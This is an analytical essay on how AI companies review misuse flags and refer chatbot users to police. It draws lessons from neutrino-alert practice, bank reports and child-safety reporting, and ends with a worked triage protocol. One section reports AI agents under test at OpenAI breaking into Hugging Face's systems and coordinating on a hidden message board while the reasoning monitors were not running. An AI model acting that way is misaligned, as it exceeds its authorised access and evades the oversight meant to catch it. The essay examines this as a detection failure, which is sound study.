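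The South Korean case has the clearest delay between a referral and a police visit. On 24 November, a man in his 40s became frustrated with Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately informed the FBI. The FBI asked South Korea's National Police Agency for help, and officers traced the man through his IP address. They reached his apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul, at about 11 a.m. on 2 December and searched it for explosives but found none. The man told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

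If Anthropic did report the threat immediately, nearly all of the eight days passed after its report. A monitor that worked an hour faster would have shortened the total delay by about half a percent. If the benefit falls to 37% of its initial value in 24 hours, almost none would remain after eight days, but if it takes 30 days to fall that far, about 77% would remain.

The man did write a threat, but the visit seems to have been a false positive for the police, since the officers decided at the apartment that there was no danger. Moon wrote that evening that the police were still considering whether he could face charges, because he had made the threat to a chatbot instead of posting it publicly. The next day, police told the news agency AFP that they had closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

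| Anthropic referral in 2026 | Message to police report | Report to police action | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, July | One day | Unknown | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
| San Francisco, August | About 90 hours | No arrest by 4 September | User says he was joking |
| Florida, September | Less than five days, including the arrest and charge | Unknown separately | Felony charge, no known verdict |
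| South Korea, November | "Immediately" | About eight days | No explosives, case closed |

These dates do not show how much of each delay came before the automated flag and how much came while the flag awaited human review. In the July and August cases, a slow monitor, a long queue or a long staff discussion would result in the same date on the police report.

### A referral without a ban

In June, a user in Oklahoma who wanted a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. A security employee checked the user's background and found a criminal history involving violence. The employee told the police he considered the threat credible, though he noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The user confirmed to the Standard that he had written the message, and said the company "did what it was supposed to do" by reporting him. He also said Anthropic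 had not banned him and he still used Claude.

OpenAI did the opposite in June 2025, when it banned a user but did not refer her. The earlier threshold model ranked a referral above a ban, but these cases show that a company need not follow that order. A ban prevents further misuse of the product but does little to stop a person with a gun. A referral may help to protect people even if the account stays open, and an open account lets the company see whether the threats continue.

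The background check added evidence that the message could not provide, but a past offence does not show that the man meant this threat.

Anthropic appears to have referred some people on weaker evidence than OpenAI required in June 2025. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That wording doesn't require proof of a plan. Its report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergency disclosures, a danger of death or serious physical injury, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Brinsa notes that Anthropic's policies do not specify who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

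A lower threshold can be reasonable if a referral only creates a record, since a record does less harm than a police visit. But the company does not control how the police respond. In the South Korean case, they put a tactical unit on standby. Anthropic should therefore estimate the harm of a false referral from what the police may do, even if its own staff only want to document the threat.

Anthropic also has an interest in these cases because its own employees may be the victims. It has useful knowledge about its buildings and staff, but it may be more willing to accept false positives when it is protecting itself. The Florida referral shows that it also reports threats against others, though one case is not enough to tell whether it applies the same threshold to them.

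### A slow response to AI agents at OpenAI

Detection was also delayed in a 2026 case that involved the actions of AI agents rather than misuse by a user. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to a summary of OpenAI's disclosures by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the company's restructuring, the agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed this the same month but did not understand its significance. Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, 46 days after the board appeared, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. It later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not run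 on these evaluations. Automated monitoring might have caught the activity sooner, but people had already seen warning signs and let the work continue.

### Why public cases give a distorted picture

The public knows about these cases largely because of what happened afterwards. The Tumbler Ridge decision became news because of the shooting, and the Florida and South Korean referrals became news because police went to someone's home. If a reviewer correctly dismisses a novelist's violent scene, there is usually no event for the press to cover, and the novelist may never learn that anyone read it.

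The resulting distortion can be very large. Suppose reviewers dismiss flags on 9,900 users, and five of those users later attack someone. If journalists investigate all five attacks and hear nothing about the other dismissals, every dismissal the public knows about will be a mistake, even though only about 0.05% of all the dismissals were.

Successful referrals can also remain hidden. The police may persuade someone to give up a plan, or a family may get help for a relative, without an arrest. The company and the police may not want to publicise such a case, and they may not know that they prevented anything. Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out referrals that the company makes on its own initiative.

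The San Francisco police records are less affected by this problem, since they include reports that led to no known arrest and had mostly stayed out of public view, such as the June, July and August cases described above. The referrals that became news without a records search look much more dramatic. But the records cover only one police department and threats against one company's staff, and they omit the flags that Anthropic decided not to report.

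This selection may also influence where companies set their thresholds. A company that misses an attacker may have to apologize, be sued and be summoned by government ministers, as OpenAI was after Tumbler Ridge, while a mistaken referral may be known only to the user, the company and the police. Companies that learn mainly from public cases are therefore likely to lower their thresholds, whether or not the additional referrals prevent enough violence to justify the mistakes. The South Korean visit is an exception because the apparent false alarm became news.

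## Which parts of the telescope procedure suit misuse review

Unlike a false IceCube alert, which wastes telescope time, a false misuse flag can harm a person. Social networks, banks and child-safety organisations have dealt with false alarms about people for years, and their records show how systems that flag people go wrong.

### Wrong bans on Facebook and Instagram

In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete the Facebook and Instagram accounts that she and her husband used for their English-teaching business. The accounts had nearly a million followers, and Meta said she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta turned her down and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, also describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY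 and lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. The accounts may therefore have contained such material even though Rodney hadn't posted it, and a closer look at the posts would not have shown that she wasn't responsible.

Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools banned the five accounts that The New York Times asked about. Even if this is right, the number of wrong bans may not fall. If the new tools make 15% more decisions than the staff did, the number of mistakes stays about the same.

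### Bank reports that few people use

American banks must report suspicious-looking transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports in one year but does not give the share that proved useful. According to the same review, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal unit began with a bank filing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites this figure against FinCEN's claims of success. But the figure is a share of investigations, so it doesn't measure precision, which is the share of reports that prove useful.

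FinCEN's other figures show that about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4%, named people under investigation in five FBI programs. This is a rough estimate of the share of reports that are useful. The true share is probably higher, because other agencies use the reports too and a report can become useful years later.

In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) told Congress that banks report too much because they face penalties for leaving something out. A bank has to file a report if it cannot identify a lawful purpose for a transaction. He also said that cautious banks drop ordinary customers after classing them as high-risk. Court speaks for the large banks that pay for this reporting, so he has a reason to play down its value. But an AI company faces a similar pressure to over-report after a case like Tumbler Ridge.

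About 1,400 officials who search these reports answered a survey, and 90% said the data helped to identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. Thomson Reuters considers it unresolved whether the reports lead to meaningful results, and expects AI agents to produce many more reports.

### Child-safety reports that the police cannot use

American law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes the reports available to the police. OpenAI filed 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with about two referrals a day over possible violence. It doesn't publish how many of the reports were confirmed or investigated.

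Amazon's AI division filed about 1.1 million reports in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, human reviewers later found that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed 4,376. Amazon's system scanned material from the public web instead of users' chats, so these mistakes probably harmed investigators more than users. Amazon now has people check each detection before it sends a report. If each check took ten seconds, checking all 1.1 million would take about 3,000 hours, or less than two years of one person's work.

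A correct report can also be useless if nobody can act on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. Of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on, they judged over 80% impossible to act on. More than 90% of the reports from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, originally had too little information about the user, and xAI later resubmitted them with more. Precision doesn't measure whether a report can be acted on, but in the threshold formula, one that can't be has a benefit close to zero, however likely it is to be true.

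### The arguments for and against wider reporting

NCMEC complains about missing reports as well as bad ones. It says that the gaming platform Roblox reported far fewer cases of sadistic exploitation than members of the public did, and that Meta failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the inquiry, wants to ensure "every suspected incident of online child exploitation is detected, reported and addressed."

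OpenAI makes a related argument about violence, saying that the police, families and mental health professionals bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach" that it lacks. On this view, a company need not be certain before it refers a case, because the police can find out things it cannot.

One of the two news stories that OpenAI cites as evidence shows how much good or harm such a referral can do. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed for two months how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held the man for 54 days before releasing him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI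 handed over only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

Detention does far more harm than the police visit in the earlier example, which counted as 500 units on the invented scale. Suppose weeks in jail count as 5,000 units and one in ten false referrals leads to them. The average harm of a false referral is then 950 units, and the threshold for a referral rises from 33% to 49%.

The civil-liberties argument starts with what people tell a chatbot. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group concerned with privacy and free expression. A technologist from a digital rights organisation said that these conversations can include "highly personal information, sometimes more than users would share" with a search engine. Participants also worried about reverse searches, in which the authorities ask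 a company who typed certain words. One such search helped solve a child-safety case. Abdalla calls that use appropriate but warns that, without safeguards, others could misuse the technique.

That discussion was about government demands, but it also applies to misuse review, because a government can later demand any conversation a company has kept for its reviewers. Wider reporting and longer retention therefore put privacy at risk even if every reviewer behaves perfectly.

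### Five differences from astronomy

The harm to the person flagged is only one of five differences between the two fields.

Real cases are rare in both neutrino detection and misuse review, but about 31% of IceCube's alerts are real because an event's energy helps separate cosmic neutrinos from the background. No single measurement separates a user planning an attack from a novelist writing about one, so most misuse flags will probably still be false alarms even after several automatic checks.

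Unlike neutrinos, people who misuse AI can also adapt to avoid detection. A false alert that occupies a telescope in Namibia takes no time from one in Arizona, whereas every misuse flag joins the same reviewers' queue. Finally, IceCube publishes its alerts for anyone to check, while companies keep their flags secret.

The table gives a judgement on whether each part of the astronomers' procedure would still work given each difference between telescope alerts and misuse review. Nobody seems to have tested this, so the judgements are inferences from each field's own evidence.

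| Part of the procedure | Harm to the target | Few real cases | Opponents who adapt | One shared queue | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded alerts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Quick notice, then correction | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Retraction | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Private channels | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
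| Slow accumulation of weak signals | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Recipients who choose whether to act | No | No | No | No | No |

### Grades and stated confidence

Alert grades are more useful to a misuse team than to astronomers, because the team can use them to decide which cases wait in the queue. The company can also use grades to limit harm by setting the most serious step it may take at each grade.

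A grade has to change where a report goes. In a letter to Senator Grassley, Meta (2026) describes a category it introduced with NCMEC in September 2025 for sexualised messages without aggravating factors. NCMEC was supposed to pass these reports on for information only, but in January 2026 Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them straight to investigators. Meta says fixing the error cut the number of reports reaching investigators by about 45%, excluding reports about abuse images. Meta wrote the letter to answer NCMEC's criticism, so its account is not neutral.

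When real misuse is rare, most flags in even the top grade may be false, and a name like "high-risk user" would mislead reviewers as the 30% figure for Bronze alerts misleads astronomers. People misusing the AI will also try to word their messages so that they get the lowest grade. The company can find out whether this is happening only if someone reads a sample of the lowest-grade flags.

IceCube's confidence score, signalness, is harder to adapt to misuse review. IceCube calculates it from simulated events, and nobody can simulate would-be attackers as reliably. Real cases are too rare to check the probabilities quickly, and an accurate probability may become wrong within months if attackers change their methods.

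Results from another kind of classifier suggest that a company can't adopt someone else's figure either. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) covers a new OpenAI classifier for images of child sexual abuse. At one company that tested it, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things on different traffic, so a third company couldn't use either to predict its own results. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that when the makers of such tools don't publish error rates, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly and misdirect reviewers.

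The recipient of a flag may need reasons more than a number. Meta uses a classifier to detect children who claim to be adults. Police told the company that they could not get a judge's permission to request records because its reports did not explain why it thought a user was a child. Meta then added an explanation and more of the conversation to its reports. Since December 2025 it has also labelled reports in which the classifier is the only evidence that the user is a child. A misuse flag could carry a similar label when a model's score is the only evidence.

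### Corrections and retractions

A quick first notice suits misuse review if it triggers only steps that the company can undo. Banks already work this way in some fraud cases. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN rapid-response program, and its partners froze half the money. A freeze keeps the money in place while someone investigates, and the bank can release it if the report was wrong.

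OpenAI has adopted a similar step for attempts to find child abuse material. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT shows a warning, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously about information that could be misused. A novelist would get less detail about weapons, but no human reviewer would need to read the draft.

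A referral is different because the company can't reverse what the police do. The company should therefore wait for the correction before making one, unless an attack may be only hours away. In the reviewers' shared queue, each new version of a flag should replace the old one, or one conversation will take up several places.

When an alert from gravitational-wave detectors reports a possible collision of black holes or neutron stars, IceCube looks for neutrinos from the same part of the sky, and it repeats the search whenever the alert is revised. IceCube labels each result with the version of the alert it used, according to NASA's guide. If a misuse team recorded which version of an assessment each ban or referral relied on, it would know which of them relied on an assessment that it had since changed.

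Companies can also retract flags, as Amazon did with its false child-safety reports. But none of those reports had identified a suspect, so the police had nobody to visit. If Brazilian prosecutors dropped the case against the farmer, he would not get back his 54 days. A retraction also has to reach everyone who received the flag, including other companies. Secrecy makes this less likely because the user may not know there is anything to correct.

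An alert or flag should never count as confirmed just because no one has retracted it. IceCube retracts very few alerts, although about 70% are false, and reviewers will likewise never find clear evidence against most false misuse flags. A misuse team should therefore record an outcome for every flag it closes, even if that outcome is "not enough evidence", and delete what it no longer needs.

### Private channels and weak signals

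IceCube limits private alerts to what each partner can handle. This practice suits misuse review because companies must keep flags about individuals private anyway, and police forces differ in how much they can investigate. Urgent cases can have their own channel. Meta says it resolved more than 9,000 emergency requests from American authorities in 2024, or about 25 a day, in an average of 67 minutes.

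A private channel can spread mistakes. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a program through which companies exchange signals about child exploitation. These signals will make it harder for an offender banned by one company to move to another, but they will also obstruct someone like Rodney, whose accounts were controlled by hackers. A company that receives a signal should therefore look for its own evidence before it acts.

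Weak flags will sometimes cluster on one user by chance, as neutrinos do in IceCube's data. Suppose a service has 20 million users, and an innocent user gets a weak flag by chance once every ten months on average. About 3,100 innocent users would then get three or more in a single month. The real number would be higher, because some innocent users, such as crime writers, would keep attracting weak flags.

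Accumulating weak signals is still worthwhile, since many attackers may never write a single alarming message. They can weaken this method by spreading their questions over several accounts. It also requires the company to store conversations that have led to nothing so far, which worries civil-liberties groups. A fixed expiry date for each weak signal would limit both the clusters that arise by chance and the amount of material stored.

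### Why reviewers can't be free to ignore an alert

Astronomers can ignore any alert. If MAGIC is busy, H.E.S.S. may look instead, and if nobody looks, one possible discovery is lost. All five differences make this arrangement unsuitable for misuse review.

If several teams could review the same misuse flag, each would read the same private conversation, which would multiply the harm to an innocent user. Because most flags are false, each team would also have good reason to leave them to the others, and an opponent could send decoys until people stopped choosing to look. In practice there is only one queue, so a flag that its reviewers skip goes unread, and secrecy prevents outsiders from reviewing it.

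The American bank-report system lets recipients choose freely which alerts about people to follow up. FinCEN stores the reports, and officials from 464 agencies can search them whenever they want. They and other federal partners made more than 63.9 million searches in the 2025 fiscal year. An old report can help a new investigation, but reports about innocent customers also remain in the database, and nobody has to decide whether a particular report was justified.

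A company should instead assign each serious flag to a named person with a deadline. Police forces that receive referrals can still, like the telescope teams, say how many cases they can handle and which ones helped. Banks rarely get this kind of feedback on their reports. According to Court, even the examiners who judge the banks' reporting may not know how the police use a report.

### A worked protocol for an imagined service

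Suppose a chatbot service wants to find users who seriously intend to hurt someone. Two of the numbers below come from Cunningham and colleagues' month-long test of filters on live traffic, which looked for a different kind of misuse. The rest are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 10 million | Assumed |
| Real cases | 1 in a million, or 10 a day | Assumed |
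| Share that a cheap screen passes on | 5.5% | Measured on other traffic |
| Share left after a stronger model reads them | 0.05% | Measured on other traffic |
| Real cases left after these two stages | 9, then 8 | Assumed |
| Third check, which uses account history and takes five minutes | Removes 90% of false flags and 5% of real ones | Assumed |
| Benefit of stopping a real case | 1,000 units | Assumed |
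| Work of one check | 1 unit | Assumed |
| Harm of a mistaken reading, ban and police visit | 10, 100 and 500 units | Assumed |
| Time for the benefit to fall to 37% | 24 hours | Assumed |
| Largest average loss allowed while a flag waits | 2 units | Assumed |

The automatic stages reduce ten million conversations to about 500 flags.

| After | Conversations left | Real cases among them | Share real |
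|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| Cheap screen | 550,000 | 9 | 0.002% |
| Stronger model | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |
| Account history | 507 | 7.6 | 1.5% |

The company then sorts the 507 flags by score. How well the scores separate real cases from false ones is another assumption.

| Grade | Flags a day | Real | Share real | Review starts within | Steps allowed before review |
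|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 20 | 4 | 20% | 15 minutes | More cautious answers; a pause of up to 24 hours if the chatbot itself could supply the means of attack |
| Ordinary | 150 | 3 | 2% | 2.5 hours | More cautious answers |
| Stored | 337 | 0.6 | 0.2% | No routine review | None; the flag expires after 30 days |

Under the threshold formula, a flag is worth reading if its chance of being real is above 1.1%. Urgent and ordinary flags are above this threshold, but stored ones aren't. The deadlines come from the same values. An urgent flag is worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units on average and loses 2 units in about 15 minutes. An ordinary flag is worth 20 units and takes two and a half hours to lose 2 units.

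If an urgent flag takes 30 minutes to review and an ordinary one takes ten, reviewers spend 35 hours a day reading flags. They spend another five hours a day on 20 stored flags, chosen at random, and ten invented cases with known answers. The stored flags fall below the threshold, so reading them involves some intrusion, which the company accepts to measure what it misses. This sample of stored flags should contain about 13 real cases a year. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the invented cases, but the software must stop them from becoming referrals.

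If reviewers send six of the seven real cases and a tenth of the false ones to an investigator, investigators get 22 cases a day. At an hour each, these cases bring the total to 62 hours a day. To keep the queue short, the company plans for reviewers to be busy 80% of the time, so it needs about 78 staff hours a day, or 18 people who each work 30 hours a week. If two of them can always drop other work for an urgent flag, about 3% of urgent flags will still miss the 15-minute deadline.

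On these numbers, a ban requires a person's judgement and at least a 9% chance that the flag is real. A referral requires at least 33%, and two people should reach that estimate separately. The average case that reaches an investigator is only 27% likely to be real, so a reviewer's suspicion alone is not enough for a referral. If investigators refer five of the six real cases and three of the 16 harmless people, 62% of referrals would be real. That is above the 33% threshold, but the police would still contact more than 1,000 harmless people a year.

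The company refers five of the ten real cases each day. The automatic stages and the decision not to read stored flags lose three, and human reviewers lose the other two.

### The number that changes the design most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows the precision of referrals if the company does not notice the change and keeps its old cut-offs.

| Change | Flags worth reading | Deadline for urgent flags | Precision of referrals |
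|---|---|---|---|
| None | Urgent and ordinary | 15 minutes | 62% |
| Real cases are ten times rarer | Urgent only | 2 hours | 14% |
| Stopping a real case is worth 100 units | Urgent only | 2.5 hours | 62% |
| The benefit falls to 37% in 2.4 hours | Urgent and ordinary | 90 seconds | 62% |
| The third check removes 73% of false flags, as the agent in SIR-Bench did | Urgent only | 34 minutes | 38% |

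The base rate matters most. A tenfold drop in the benefit has almost the same effect on what is worth reading as a tenfold drop in the base rate, because that decision depends roughly on the product of the two. The drop in benefit also raises the threshold for a referral to 84%. But the company sets the benefit, so it knows when that value changes. If real cases are rarer than the company thinks, its staff may see nothing unusual while the police visit six harmless people for every real suspect.

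One real case in a million conversations may well be too high a rate to assume. The imagined service makes eight referrals a day, while OpenAI made just over two, even though ChatGPT almost certainly handles far more than ten million conversations a day. OpenAI may apply a stricter test or miss more cases, but the comparison is a reason to start with one in ten million. At that rate, reading only urgent flags would bring the precision of referrals back up to about 49%.

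The company could therefore begin by reviewing urgent flags and a random sample of 20 ordinary flags a day. After 50 days, its reviewers would have read 1,000 ordinary flags. About 20 of those should be real cases if the true rate is one conversation in a million, and about two if it is one in ten million. Reviewers will misjudge some flags, but the difference is large enough that the company could probably tell which rate is closer to the truth before it hires anyone to read the rest.
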